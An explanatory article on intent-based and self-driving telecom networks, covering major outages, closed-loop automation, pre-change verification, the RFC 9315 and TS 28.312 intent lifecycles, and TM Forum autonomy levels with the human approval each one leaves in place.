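# Intent-based and self-driving networks: automated changes and the checks that gate them

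## How networks are changed, automated and checked

A self-driving network is a communications network in which software measures the traffic, decides how the equipment should behave and changes its settings, with little or no human work. In an intent-based network, people state an outcome they want (an intent), such as a secure connection between two offices, and software works out the settings that deliver it. Network operators, including phone companies, internet providers and companies that run large data centers, have pursued such ideas since the early 2000s as their networks outgrew what engineers could adjust by hand. But an automated change can go wrong faster and in more places than a manual one, so it is important to have gates, which are checks that a proposed change must pass before it reaches the live network.

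### Configurations and their failures

Every router, switch and base station follows a configuration, a file of settings that engineers write or software generates. The file specifies the device's links, the neighbors it exchanges routes with, its preferences among those routes, and filters that block certain packets (small blocks of data) or route announcements. A router uses its configuration and its neighbors' announcements to compute a forwarding table, which lists the outgoing link for each range of destination addresses. Because routers pass routes on to one another, an error in one router's configuration can disrupt devices far away.

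Rogers, a Canadian operator, lost its network this way on 8 July 2022, in the sixth phase of an upgrade. Staff had removed a filter from the configuration of its distribution routers, according to *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, a summary from the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator. The consultants' full report, as quoted in the mailing-list message *Rogers 2022 network outage, Xona Report*, describes a "flood of IP routing information" into the core routers. Mobile, home internet and 9-1-1 emergency traffic all ran through that one core. In February 2024, an equipment configuration error in a network change at AT&T, an American operator, affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls. Those figures come from the Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*, which relays an investigation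 by the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016), the usual reference for failure counts, analyzed all 103 post-mortem reports that Google's staff had written on large network failures over two years. Nearly 70 of the 103 failures happened during a management operation on the affected part of the network, such as a software rollout, a router upgrade or the replacement of parts. The operation was not always the cause. Google scheduled 58 such operations in a typical week, but these figures don't give a failure rate, because the reports cover only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and the count of operations omits some automated ones. About 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, while the target for users' traffic was a few minutes of downtime a month. The root causes fell into 19 categories,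 none of which accounted for more than 13 failures.

Google's later figures are consistent with this. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger causal claim, attributing at least 58% of the outages in Google's data-center networks since 2018 to management operations.

Automation contributed to failures described in the 2016 study. In one case, a script upgraded control software after taking physical links out of service in a carefully chosen order. Engineers had meanwhile begun to bundle links into larger logical ones, which needed a slightly different order. The script still used the old order and cut a whole data-center cluster off from both of Google's long-distance networks.

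### The closed loop

That script followed fixed steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, call this open-loop automation because the results do not feed back into the actions. In a closed loop, the results inform later actions. Rexford (2020), in *Closing the Network Control Loop*, summarizes such a loop as "measure, analyze and adapt", with "dials" to read and "knobs" to turn.

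Suppose an operator has two links to a neighboring network, each able to carry 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and wants neither to run above 80% of capacity. With the steps spelled out, the loop runs as follows:

1. Measure: the software reads a load of 9 Gb/s on the first link and 3 Gb/s on the second.
2. Analyze: the first link is over its limit, and the software identifies the destinations that account for the load.
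3. Decide: moving 3 Gb/s to the second link would leave 6 Gb/s on each.
4. Act: the software changes the border router's route preference for enough destinations to move that amount.
5. Measure again: if the first link now carries 6 Gb/s and the second 8.5, demand has shifted in the meantime, and the loop starts over.

Feamster and Rexford (2017), in *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves*, express this kind of decision as an optimization problem. Let v_ij be the traffic that enters the network at point i and leaves at point j, and r_ijℓ the fraction of it that crosses link ℓ. The load on the link is then u_ℓ = Σ_ij r_ijℓ v_ij. If c_ℓ is the link's capacity, the software looks for the routing that minimizes Σ_ℓ f(u_ℓ/c_ℓ), where f is a convex function that rises more and more steeply as a link fills. If f squares its input, the sum in the example drops from 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 to 0.36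 + 0.36 = 0.72, the lowest value for any split of the 12 Gb/s. The formula doesn't specify how often to measure or move traffic, and a loop that reacts to every fluctuation keeps moving traffic back and forth.

### From autonomic computing to intent

The loop predates its use in networks. In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage, and proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) gave the idea its standard form, in which a manager program monitors, analyzes, plans and executes. In the paper's example, an accounting system installs five new modules, detects faulty output from three of them in tests, and immediately returns to the old version while a diagnostic program looks for the cause.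 Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually, with automation first gathering information, then advising, and only later acting on lower-level decisions. They also thought it "virtually impossible" to build test systems that match the size and complexity of real ones.

The same year, David Clark and colleagues proposed a "knowledge plane" for the internet. This layer of software, spread through the network, would hold a model of what the network was supposed to do and use artificial intelligence to diagnose faults and give advice.

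By 2017 automated networks were being compared to self-driving cars rather than to the nervous system. Feamster and Rexford argued that real networks had become too complex for equations that describe one protocol at a time, and that operators needed models learned from data on the whole system. An engineer would state a goal, and software would derive from it what to measure, infer and change. They wanted people out of the loop "whenever possible". Their agenda covers stating policy, learning from data, and computing fast enough inside the switches, but none of these parts is about checks that a change must pass before it is applied.

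Vendors adopted the word "intent" at about the same time, and their usage did include checking. In *Intent-based networking*, Lerner (2017), an analyst at the research firm Gartner, listed four abilities of an intent-based system: translating a business policy into a configuration and validating it, applying it, tracking the state of the network, and continuously confirming that the policy still holds, with corrective action if it does not. In June of that year Cisco (2017), the largest maker of network equipment, launched products under the name, with 75 organizations in early trials. In an example from *What is Intent-Based Networking?* by Juniper, a rival manufacturer, an engineer asks for a secure tunnel between network A and network B and describes the traffic that should use it. The software chooses the devices and writes all their configurations.

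Some engineers saw little new in this. The blog post *Intent-Based Networking* (2020) objects that any decent routing protocol already meets the usual definition, since it works from an abstraction of the network, validates continuously and repairs faults on its own. The objection is fair for broken links, but an ordinary routing protocol has no separate statement of the wanted outcome to check its result against, so it spreads a wrong route as readily as a right one. Clemm (2022), in *Intent-Based Networking*, a draft from an internet research group, concedes that people use the terms "loosely and inconsistently". Standards bodies have since tried to define the life cycle of an intent.

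### Ways to limit a bad change

Operators contain bad changes in four main ways. They check a change before applying it, have a person approve it, apply it to a small part of the network first, and monitor the result so that they can undo it.

Checks run before a change is applied range from a scan for typing errors to a trial run in an emulated network, and they catch mistakes without any loss of service. At Google, a faulty wildcard (a symbol that stands for many device names) once drained hundreds of devices instead of the intended two. To drain a device is to move traffic away from it. For changes this broad, Google's tools now require one list of devices to drain and a separate list of devices to leave alone, and they reject the change if the lists conflict. A check is of little use if its model of the network is wrong. Govindan and colleagues report that before a 30-hour job on one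 cluster's power supply, engineers predicted a capacity loss of about 30% and judged the work safe, but the real loss exceeded 50%. The model can also go out of date. During a five-day job to split one border router into two, failures in other cities sent extra traffic through that router.

A human reviewer can ask whether a change makes sense. TechRadar's *The FCC reveals what was behind the AT&T outage* reports that the FCC criticized AT&T for not following best practices such as thorough testing, review and approval; the error took effect three minutes after the change. But reviewers are limited by what they know. Google's early reviewers used a rule of thumb that a job was risky if it left less than half the capacity, and as the network grew more complex, such coarse estimates led to failures. Review also takes time, and an average Google data-center network undergoes one hardware repair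 every 35 minutes, or about forty a day, not counting upgrades.

Staged rollout limits the damage from unforeseen errors. Google may install new switch software on 0.1% of the rack switches in a small cluster, watch this "canary" for a few days or a week, and then install it on more switches. This works when faults show early, but Liu and colleagues describe "slow wrecks", in which each stage does too little harm to notice. In one incident, mismatched settings pushed somewhat more traffic onto slower links at each step, and packet loss began only after the change had reached many parts of the network.

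Monitoring can catch a fault whatever its cause, but measurements of users' service show a fault only once that service has begun to degrade. The monitors may also fail along with the network. When software at Google mistakenly decommissioned many live rack switches, no packet-loss alarm sounded because the monitoring system had shut down its own probes beneath those switches. Rollback restores settings but not necessarily service. AT&T reversed its change within two hours, Android Authority reports, but so many phones then tried to register again that they overwhelmed the registration systems, and full recovery took more than 12 hours. If a change locks engineers out of the devices, they may have no way to reverse it.

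Google relied for years on each team to follow good practice, then built these safeguards into CAPA, a software layer between the programs that request changes and the devices. Only CAPA can reach the devices' management controls. With a few exceptions, a program must request a drain before changing equipment, and CAPA approves it only if enough capacity will remain, usually three of four parallel sections. CAPA also limits how many clusters can change at once. It can automatically reverse a drain if the network's health worsens while the drain is under way, but in 2024 it could not yet automatically reverse a completed drain or the operation that follows.

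Liu and colleagues reviewed the outages that operations triggered from 2018 to 2022 and judged which mechanisms had prevented or softened each one, or would have done so. Rate limits combined with monitoring applied to 74% of the outages, and the capacity minimum applied to 47%. Nothing in CAPA would have helped with 16%. Serious incidents from operations, relative to the size of the network, fell by 73% over the period, after more than doubling in 2019. The system's builders made these judgments themselves, in hindsight and without a controlled trial, which they believed customers would not tolerate.

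### What a network verifier does

A test sends some packets and records whether they arrive, while a network verifier uses formal verification to prove from the configurations what would happen to every packet its model covers. The verifier needs a model of the network and an invariant, which is a property that must always hold. The guaranteed-safe design for AI requires much the same components.

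Picture three routers, A, B and C, each linked to the other two. A rack of servers connects to A, and C connects to the internet. The model consists of the links and these rules for internet traffic:

| Router | Rule now | Rule after the proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| A | Send everything to C | Send everything to B |
| B | Discard packets for 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255; send the rest to C | No change |
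| C | Send everything out to the internet | No change |

The invariant, which currently holds, is that every packet from the rack to an internet address leaves through C. An engineer wants to clear the link between A and C of traffic for repairs and proposes to route A's traffic through B, not knowing that B has an old filter.

The verifier groups addresses that every router treats the same way, which avoids checking all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses one by one. Here it finds two groups. Packets for most addresses travel from A to B to C and out, as they should, but packets for the 256 filtered addresses stop at B. The verifier reports that the invariant fails and returns a counterexample, a specific case that shows the failure. In this one, a packet from the rack to 198.51.100.7 passes from A to B, and B discards it. The gate blocks the change until the engineer has dealt with the filter. A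 test of 1,000 random addresses would have had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of hitting the filtered block.

Researchers built such tools in the early 2010s, including Header Space Analysis, which checks a network's existing rules, and VeriFlow, which checks changes as they arrive.

The proof is only as reliable as the model. If B had been sending its internet traffic through A, and A switched over before B did, packets would loop between the two routers, and a verifier that checked only the final rules would miss the loop. A model of forwarding rules also leaves out switches that crash on reading their settings and technicians who unplug the wrong cable, both of which appear among Google's incidents. Foster, McKeown and colleagues add that nobody can check behavior against intent when the implementation is opaque, and they recommend software that is open-source or written by the operator. Similarly,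 Google's risk assessments were substantially better for the networks it had built than for those made of vendors' equipment. Liu and colleagues list verification among the tools for testing a change before release, but say it is unclear whether provable safety is feasible for a system as complex and changeable as a data-center network.

Someone also has to write the invariants down. Google's internal name service, which translates names into network addresses, depended on a little-known rule that certain routes must all have a path length of exactly three. One service announced a route that broke the rule, which drew all the name-service traffic to a single cluster and caused an outage.

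## The intent lifecycle in the IRTF, ETSI and 3GPP documents

Several standards bodies have tried to settle what an intent should contain and what software should do with it. The most general account is *Intent-Based Networking*, which the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) published in October 2022 as RFC 9315. The RFC ("request for comments") series includes research results and advice as well as internet standards. RFC 9315 is an informational document, not a standard. According to a notice at the top, it has no formal standing in the standards process of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards.

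### One requirement in three forms

RFC 9315 defines intent as operational goals and outcomes, without the steps for reaching them. It distinguishes intent from two older ways of instructing a network, service models and policies. A service model describes a particular service provided to a customer, including its parameters. A policy is a rule that prescribes what to do when an event occurs and certain conditions hold.

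Suppose a hospital sends live video from its operating theater to a specialist at a clinic in another city, and the picture must arrive within 50 milliseconds (ms). An engineer could write the requirement down in any of these forms:

| Form | The hospital's requirement |
|---|---|
| Service model | Video connection; ends: hospital and clinic; capacity: 20 Mb/s; maximum delay: 50 ms |
| Policy | When the delay exceeds 40 ms for 10 seconds, move the video to the backup route |
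| Intent | Deliver the hospital's video to the clinic within 50 ms at all times, even if other traffic slows down |

The service model records what the hospital ordered, but someone still has to program how the network provides it. The policy works only for events that its writer foresaw, and it does not help if the backup route is also congested. It also does not record its purpose, so software has no basis for choosing between two policies that conflict. The intent requires the system to find a way to meet the limit and then keep meeting it.

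In practice, these distinctions are not always clear. RFC 9315 uses the term "flow intent" for a limit on delay for one stream of traffic, with nothing else specified. This is one of three looser uses of "intent" that the RFC allows, though it criticizes "intent-washing". The hospital's example is closer to the strict sense because its clause about other traffic guides a trade-off across the network. Most commercial products do not meet the strict sense. Clemm and Eckert (2026) write in *Agentic AI for Intent-Based Networking* that many products offer structured commands for managing services across a network, but that engineers still have to work out the strategy for reaching a broad goal.

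### The life of one intent

RFC 9315 divides the work into fulfillment, which puts an intent into effect, and assurance, which establishes whether the network complies with it. For the hospital's link, the stages might run as follows:

1. Take in and refine: an engineer types "keep the hospital's video link fast". The system asks which sites, how fast, and whether other traffic may suffer, until it arrives at the intent in the table. It adds this to its store of validated intents, the "single source of truth".
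2. Translate: the system finds two routes. The southern one takes 5 ms but fills up in the evening, while the northern one takes 9 ms and has room to spare. It picks the northern route and works out settings for the six routers along it.
3. Apply: it sends the settings to the routers in a suitable order.
4. Monitor: test packets cross the link every second, and the system records their delay.
5. Check compliance: the system compares the measured 9 ms with the limit of 50 ms.
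6. Report: the engineer sees that the link is within its limit, without having to interpret packet counters.

An intent stays in force until someone withdraws it, and a network that meets it today may gradually stop doing so. RFC 9315 calls this intent drift. Suppose that over three months other teams send more and more nightly backups along the northern route, and the video's delay rises from 9 ms to 30 ms and then to 55 ms. No device has failed and nobody has changed the video's settings, so an audit of those settings would find nothing wrong, and only the comparison in step 5 reveals the problem.

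Two loops can respond to the rising delay. The inner loop runs between the intent-based system and the network, and RFC 9315 describes it as "completely autonomic", with no person involved. It would detect the delay, ideally before it reaches the limit, give the video priority over the backups, and measure again. The outer loop includes the engineer. If no setting brings the delay under 50 ms, the system reports this, and the engineer can relax the limit, give up something else or withdraw the intent.

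Under RFC 9315, a person decides on the goal, but nobody has to approve the individual configuration changes that serve it. The supervision the RFC calls for consists of reporting and escalation.

### Where a formal check could sit

Every correction by the inner loop changes router settings, and a faulty one could cut off other customers. The obvious place for a gate is between steps 2 and 3, when the system has computed the settings but no router has received them. A network verifier could then prove that the video's route exists, that no filter along it discards the video, and that other customers stay connected.

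It is harder to prove that the network will meet the delay limit. A signal takes about 5 ms to travel 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber, so a model can calculate the travel time in advance, but the time packets spend in queues depends on the load. A verifier that has only the forwarding rules can't put an upper limit on the queueing time, so the system would still have to measure the delay in step 5. Another check, at the end of step 1, could look for contradictions between the new intent and those already in the store.

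RFC 9315 requires neither check. Its lifecycle diagram has a box labeled "validate", but it belongs to assurance and compares observations of the running network with the intent. The security chapter lists "intent verification and validation" among the mechanisms that a system may have. It also suggests automatic rollback to a previous "safe" state, without defining "safe". Rollback would do little about drift in the hospital's case, because the video settings have not changed and the trouble comes from other people's traffic.

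That chapter suggests that intents concerning network security should sit at a "deeper" level, where they override other intents if necessary and only specially secured operations can change them, which would make them close to invariants.

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, first published its specification on intent, TS 28.312, in June 2022, according to *3GPP SA5 intent-driven management for mobile network* (Xu and Scott, 2024). The European standards institute ETSI, one of the partners, issued the April 2026 version as *Management and orchestration; Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (ETSI, 2026). In this specification, a "consumer" submits an intent and a "producer" fulfills it. They may be a customer and a service provider, or an operator and its equipment vendor.

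TS 28.312 gives intents a fixed format. An intent contains expectations about objects such as a radio network, and each expectation has targets made up of a name, a condition and a value, for instance "user throughput, greater than, 2 Mb/s". A separate field holds the context in which a target applies. Without it, a request to keep radio link failures below 2% when the load exceeds 50% could be misread as a request for both few failures and a high load. Software can test a target in this form directly. By contrast, RFC 9315 gives the example of an intent to collect data whenever delay fluctuates significantly, which qualifies as intent partly because it doesn't define "significantly".

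The format also lets the producer check whether an intent is feasible when it receives it, before anything changes. The check covers whether the producer can meet the targets and whether the intent might conflict with others. A producer must be able to report whether the intent is feasible and, if not, why and what changes it recommends. An intent that passes gets the state COMPLIANT. It becomes FULFILLED once the producer considers the targets met, and DEGRADED if the producer later observes that they no longer are, which is 3GPP's equivalent of drift. COMPLIANT therefore means only that the request looked achievable, whereas compliance in RFC 9315 concerns how the network behaves.

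The feasibility check is a gate on the request, and the configuration that the producer derives from that request may go unchecked. 3GPP deliberately does not standardize how a producer fulfills an intent, so a verdict of "feasible" could rest on a proof, a simulation or a rule of thumb. If the producer is a vendor's product, the operator may be unable to tell which. Foster, McKeown and colleagues objected to this kind of opacity. TS 28.312 partly addresses it by recommending, but not requiring, that a producer let the consumer find out which base stations it changed to meet an intent.

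### When intents conflict

Suppose the clinic connects through a mobile network whose operator also wants to cut the region's radio energy use by 20%. Putting some base stations to sleep saves energy but sends more traffic through the others, which delays the video. ETSI's version of TS 28.312 treats two targets as conflicting if pursuing one degrades the other. It classifies conflicts by whether the targets are in the same expectation, in different expectations of the same intent, or, as here, in different intents.

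The producer may then suspend an intent, propose a modified one or suggest another time to carry it out. The consumer can influence the outcome in advance by ranking its intents or targets. The producer must support a report format that includes conflicts ("shall", in the drafting rules), but informing the consumer of any conflict it detects is only recommended ("should").

A consumer can also supply a utility function, a formula that scores how satisfactory each possible result would be. This helps when no solution meets every target. Take two options for the clinic's region:

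- Option X gives a video delay of 40 ms and an energy saving of 12%.
- Option Y gives a video delay of 60 ms and an energy saving of 20%.

Let d be the delay in milliseconds, s the saving in percent and w the weight on delay, and suppose the operator chooses the formula U = w(1 − d/100) + (1 − w)(s/20). With w = 0.7, X scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.58, so the producer chooses X and the video stays within its limit. With w = 0.6, X still scores 0.60 but Y rises to 0.64, so the producer chooses Y, which breaks the hospital's limit. A weighted sum like this one lets a gain on one target make up for a miss on another. If the 50 ms limit must always hold, the operator has to express that another way, such as by giving the video intent a higher priority.

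TS 28.312 also provides for negotiation. In its example, a consumer requests 20% less energy use, which a producer could achieve by shrinking coverage or serving fewer users. The producer can list such alternatives with their side effects and ask the consumer to choose. The aim is to automate this exchange, so the consumer may be a program. Producers may not disclose effects on other consumers' intents, because consumers are not supposed to know of each other's intents. This protects business secrets, but a consumer whose request fails may not learn why. Notes in the April 2026 text leave the definition of an "outcome" and the way to report side effects for further study.

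ETSI's group on zero-touch network and service management (ZSM), which works toward running networks without manual steps, has explored similar remedies. Its report *Intent-driven autonomous networks; Generic aspects* (2024) considers priorities and utility goals, but ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026) states that managing conflicts among several intents "remains an ongoing challenge".

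### What each document standardizes

ETSI's ZSM group covers intents in two documents, as Buhrgard and Silva explained to 3GPP in *ZSM-3GPP discussions* (2023). The report on generic aspects covers the principles, lifecycle and modeling of intents. A companion specification, *Intent-driven Closed Loops* (2024), covers how intents combine with closed loops; coordinating the loops is a separate problem. ETSI has a second group working on the subject, Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI). *Unlocking Digital Transformation with Autonomous Networks*, by Odini, Pesando and colleagues, covers ENI's work on "cognition management" and automated use of resources alongside ZSM's work.

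TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, has concentrated on a shared vocabulary. Its *Intent Common Model* supplies terms that do not depend on the kind of network, and any intent management function that follows the scheme must support at least one version of the model. *TMF921 Intent Management API User Guide v5.0.0* (2024) describes the matching interface, through which an intent's owner can submit it, the handler can report on it, and the two can negotiate. An annex to TS 28.312 maps 3GPP's format onto TM Forum's.

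| Document | What it sets out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9315 | Definitions, principles and lifecycle functions; no data format | Informational |
| ETSI, generic aspects | Principles, lifecycle and modeling of intents | Group report, not binding |
| ETSI, closed loops | Use of intents in closed loops | Group specification |
| ETSI, 3GPP TS 28.312 | Data format, operations, states and reports for mobile networks | Technical specification; "shall" marks obligations |
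| TM Forum, common model | General vocabulary for intents | Technical report |
| TM Forum, TMF921 | Interface between an intent's owner and its handler | Specification, at beta stage in 2024 |

No law requires an operator to use any of these documents. A specification binds those who claim to conform to it or whose contracts require it. According to a draft letter from 3GPP to the ZSM group, 3GPP finished the intent features of Release 19 in June 2025 and has begun a study for Release 20.

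### AI agents enter the lifecycle

Since early 2026, both ETSI and participants in the IRTF have been adding AI agents to this scheme. *Study on the Utilization of Agents in Autonomous Networks*, a January 2026 report from ETSI's ZSM group, defines an autonomous agent as an "intent-driven" entity that runs one or more closed loops and learns from the results. Some of the agents it describes only advise people. "Supervised" agents make decisions but need approval before critical actions, and "fully autonomous" agents act without approval. Another agent can oversee a supervised agent, so supervision does not guarantee that a person reviews the change. ZSM's May report on autonomy describes autonomous systems as adaptive but less predictable than conventional automation.

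In July 2026 Clemm and Eckert went through the lifecycle in RFC 9315 stage by stage. Clemm was also that RFC's first-named author. They consider agents well suited to the early stages, where an agent can ask what an engineer means and translate the answer into commands for many different devices. They see little role for language models in reading raw measurements, which can arrive at thousands or even millions of items per second, though agents could work with summaries.

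They worry most about a rollout that fails partway, for example because one router rejects its settings. They call it "imperative" that an agent can then contain the damage and move the whole network back, or forward, into a defined state. The slides that Clemm and Eckert presented to the IRTF's network management group that month list this as a gap. The draft's section on compliance assessment, the stage that detects drift, is still empty, and its security section reads "TBD".

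Other drafts from 2026 propose gates for agents. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) sets out workflows that enforce human oversight. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Zhou, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents take in an intent and test their strategies on a digital twin, a software copy of the network where mistakes do no harm. Both drafts are proposals by individuals and have even less standing than RFC 9315.

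## Autonomy levels and where human approval sits

Human oversight can mean that an engineer approves every command or reads a report after the software has acted. Telecom operators usually describe the difference with an autonomy level, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). TM Forum maintains the scale and the tests that go with it.

### Who does what at each level

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides network operation into five tasks and assigns each one to people, to systems (software) or to both:

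| Task | 0: Manual | 1: Assisted | 2: Partial | 3: Conditional | 4: High | 5: Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution: carrying out a change | People | Both | Systems | Systems | Systems | Systems |
| Awareness: collecting and watching data | People | Both | Both | Systems | Systems | Systems |
| Analysis: finding causes, predicting trouble | People | People | Both | Both | Systems | Systems |
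| Decision: choosing what to do | People | People | People | Both | Systems | Systems |
| Intent: setting the goal and translating it | People | People | People | People | Both | Systems |
| Where the level applies | – | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | All scenarios |

3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, part of the specification TS 28.100, divides the five tasks in exactly the same way, though it gives some levels other names. It also gives a decision that a person has reviewed priority over a conflicting one that the system generated, even at Level 5. 3GPP does not specify how people and systems share a task marked "both", because that depends on the scenario.

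An older scale, from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, was more precise on this point. It has ten levels of automation. At the fifth, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if a person approves. At the sixth, it informs the person in time to stop the action and proceeds unless they do. TM Forum's entry of "both" for decisions at Level 3 could describe either arrangement, although if an engineer doesn't respond, the change is blocked under the first and goes ahead under the second.

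An entry of "people" in the decision row doesn't guarantee that anyone approves a particular change. TM Forum defines Level 2 as closed-loop operation of specific equipment under fixed rules, yet assigns the decisions at that level to people. These are consistent if people make the decisions in advance by writing the rules. A Level 2 loop could then change a live network without anyone looking at that change.

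### One repair at Level 3 and at Level 4

Suppose that a control card in a base station hangs and new calls start to fail. A restart would fix the card but would cut off everyone connected to the station for five minutes. The repair might go like this:

| Task | At Level 3 | At Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Software groups 40 alarms into one incident | The same |
| Analysis | Software suggests a hung card or a weak power supply; an engineer reads the logs and settles on the card | Software settles on the card |
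| Decision | Software proposes a restart; an engineer approves it or postpones it until night | Software chooses the restart and its time |
| Execution | Software restarts the card and checks that calls connect | The same |
| Intent | Engineers write the rules that the software follows | Engineers state a goal, such as restoring service without dropping calls in progress; software derives the rules |

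In this version, the engineer approves the restart at Level 3. At Level 4, the engineer approves only the goal and its limits, before any card has failed. An engineer reviewing the incident might think of an emergency call in progress, but the software will account for such calls only if someone has set it up to do so.

The blueprint's Level 4 target for fault management still requires manual review for high-risk commands and for certain faults that software could repair remotely. The target doesn't define what makes a command high-risk, so the operator's list determines whether an engineer reviews a command such as a restart before it runs. TM Forum also expects people to keep doing a good deal of the work. Software should handle at least 90% of fault types, and for tuning radio quality it should complete just over 60% of routine jobs from start to finish.

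In 3GPP's *Generic classification of autonomous network level*, a Level 4 system for network optimization analyzes possible adjustments and chooses among them itself. Any check on that choice must then also be software, unless the operator adds a human review.

### A grade for one task

The last row of TM Forum's table covers scenarios, each of which combines one kind of work with one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network (RAN). An operator can reach Level 4 in that scenario and still plan new sites by hand, so it can't claim Level 4 for its whole network on that basis.

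Telecoms Tech News (2026) describes a typical case. In June 2026, Australia's national broadband operator, NBN Co, and the equipment maker Ericsson earned the country's first Level 4 validation. It covers service assurance for one service on the fixed wireless network, specifically the handling of atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades connections. According to Ericsson, an AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, and generates and applies a fix, with automatic rollback, all without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That phrase excludes whatever the operator counts as non-standard, and Telecoms Tech News advises readers to ask how often non-standard cases occur and who is on duty when they do. It also cites the research firm TeckNexus, which tracked 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from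 exception handling.

### How operators earn a level

Operators grade themselves with TM Forum's Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Tool (ANLET), a set of questionnaires, one for each scenario. About two dozen operators tried early versions in 2024, and their first results showed that the questionnaires needed work before scores could be compared, according to TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*. TM Forum then issued standard versions, starting with fault management in the RAN and in the core network. Scores can fall between whole levels. The Thai operator AIS, for example, went from 3.2 to 3.8 in RAN fault management between October 2024 and November 2025.

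Operators that grade their own networks can overstate their autonomy level. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, predicted at a TM Forum event that without external review every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025. *Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024) surveyed 111 people at 82 companies, and 82% of respondents found evaluating levels credibly at least somewhat of a challenge.

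In June 2025 TM Forum introduced a validation service. Its own *DTW Ignite* (2025) says the service turns an operator's self-evaluation into an "independently audited" benchmark. Only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training may submit an assessment. The audit adds an outside reviewer, but TM Forum's members include operators seeking certificates and the vendors whose products earn them.

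At an event in November 2025, TM Forum (2025) announced 35 new certificates for 21 operator networks, for a total of 48 since June. Eleven of the 21 networks were provincial branches of China Mobile or China Telecom. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, which summarizes a March 2026 TM Forum report, puts the number of certificates presented in November at 37. Certificates also exist for Levels 2 and 3, so these figures are not counts of Level 4 achievements.

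According to Fierce Network's account of the March 2026 report, TM Forum also found the ANLET tool too subjective and high-level, and is working on improvements. This weakens the validated scores too, because strict auditing doesn't make a vague question more precise. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), executives at Blue Planet go further and accuse operators of publicly inflating their levels, though Blue Planet sells rival automation software and so has a commercial reason to criticize the current state of automation.

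### What certified operators report

The benefits that operators report are large. When it launched the validation service, TM Forum (2025) listed these among others:

- China Mobile, "nearing" Level 4 in several domains, had 80% fewer major network faults and had saved more than 3,200 person-years of labor and 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity.
- Telefónica Vivo, in Brazil, had reached Level 4 in planning its transmission network. It had made "route convergence" up to 90% more efficient and shortened the approval of budgets by 60%.
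- TDC NET, in Denmark, had become the first operator with a validated Level 4, for saving energy in its RAN. Its entry mentions "a path to" lower operating costs but gives no figure.

By March 2026, China Mobile had also reported cutting back-office maintenance staff by more than 30% and average repair time by 30% after reaching Level 4 in its operations centers.

The operators supplied these numbers. Validation confirms the autonomy level, which describes who performs a task, but not the savings. TDC NET was the first to pass validation, so Telefónica Vivo's Level 4 was based on the self-assessment tool at the time. The announcement gives no baseline years and doesn't compare these networks with similar ones that stayed at a lower level, so other improvements, such as newer equipment, could account for part of the gains. China Mobile's drop in major faults is the figure most closely related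 to safety, but it doesn't show how many automated changes went wrong or how many of those the company had to reverse.

### Does a level require a check?

Neither TM Forum's table nor 3GPP's has a row for verifying a change before it reaches the network or for undoing it afterwards. Such requirements are most likely to be in the questionnaire on change management. Change management is also the area where operators rate themselves lowest. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks*, an analysis of ANLET results from 45 operators, reports an average of 1.9 for change management, against 2.7 for fault management and 3.9 for energy efficiency. Bain attributes the low scores to old support systems and data scattered across departments.

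In September 2025, TM Forum released a change management questionnaire for mobile networks, *GB1524A Wireless Network Change Management Questionnaire v1.0.0* (2025). Its public summary does not reproduce the questions and mentions neither verification nor rollback. The summary of a general questionnaire from that May, TM Forum's *GB1059E Change Management Questionnaire v1.0.0* (2025), also does not mention rollback, but it requires configuration changes to include "evaluation before & after the execution". That evaluation could be a formal proof, a trial on a digital twin or an engineer's quick look at a dashboard.

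Each question in the general version has four possible answers, from A (most autonomous) to D. On such a scale, an operator moves up when its engineers stop reviewing changes, and the other questions determine whether a software check must replace them. The public documents therefore establish that some evaluation is required, but not that a Level 4 change must pass a gate or be reversible. Individual systems can still have these features. For example, NBN Co's system has rollback.

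TM Forum measures failed changes separately, in a model of business value. If an operator makes N major changes and a fraction s of them succeed the first time, the model estimates that they cause (1 − s) × N major faults. For 1,000 changes and a 99% success rate, the estimate is 10 major faults. If automation lets the operator make 3,000 changes at the same success rate, its autonomy level may well rise, but the estimate triples to 30.

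The general questionnaire also distinguishes changes by how they get approval. A change advisory board reviews "normal" changes at a weekly meeting. "Standard" changes are common, low-risk and follow a set procedure, so they are pre-approved. This saves the board from discussing hundreds of routine jobs, but it makes correct labeling as important as the review, because a dangerous change labeled low-risk may never reach a reviewer.

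### The Rogers change that counted as low-risk

A wrong label of this kind preceded the Rogers outage of July 2022. Xona Partners, the consultants who reviewed the outage for the CRTC, found that Rogers had initially rated its seven-phase network upgrade "High" risk. The company's risk algorithm lowered the rating to "Medium" as earlier phases succeeded, and the rating was "Low" by the sixth phase, which included the removal of the filter.

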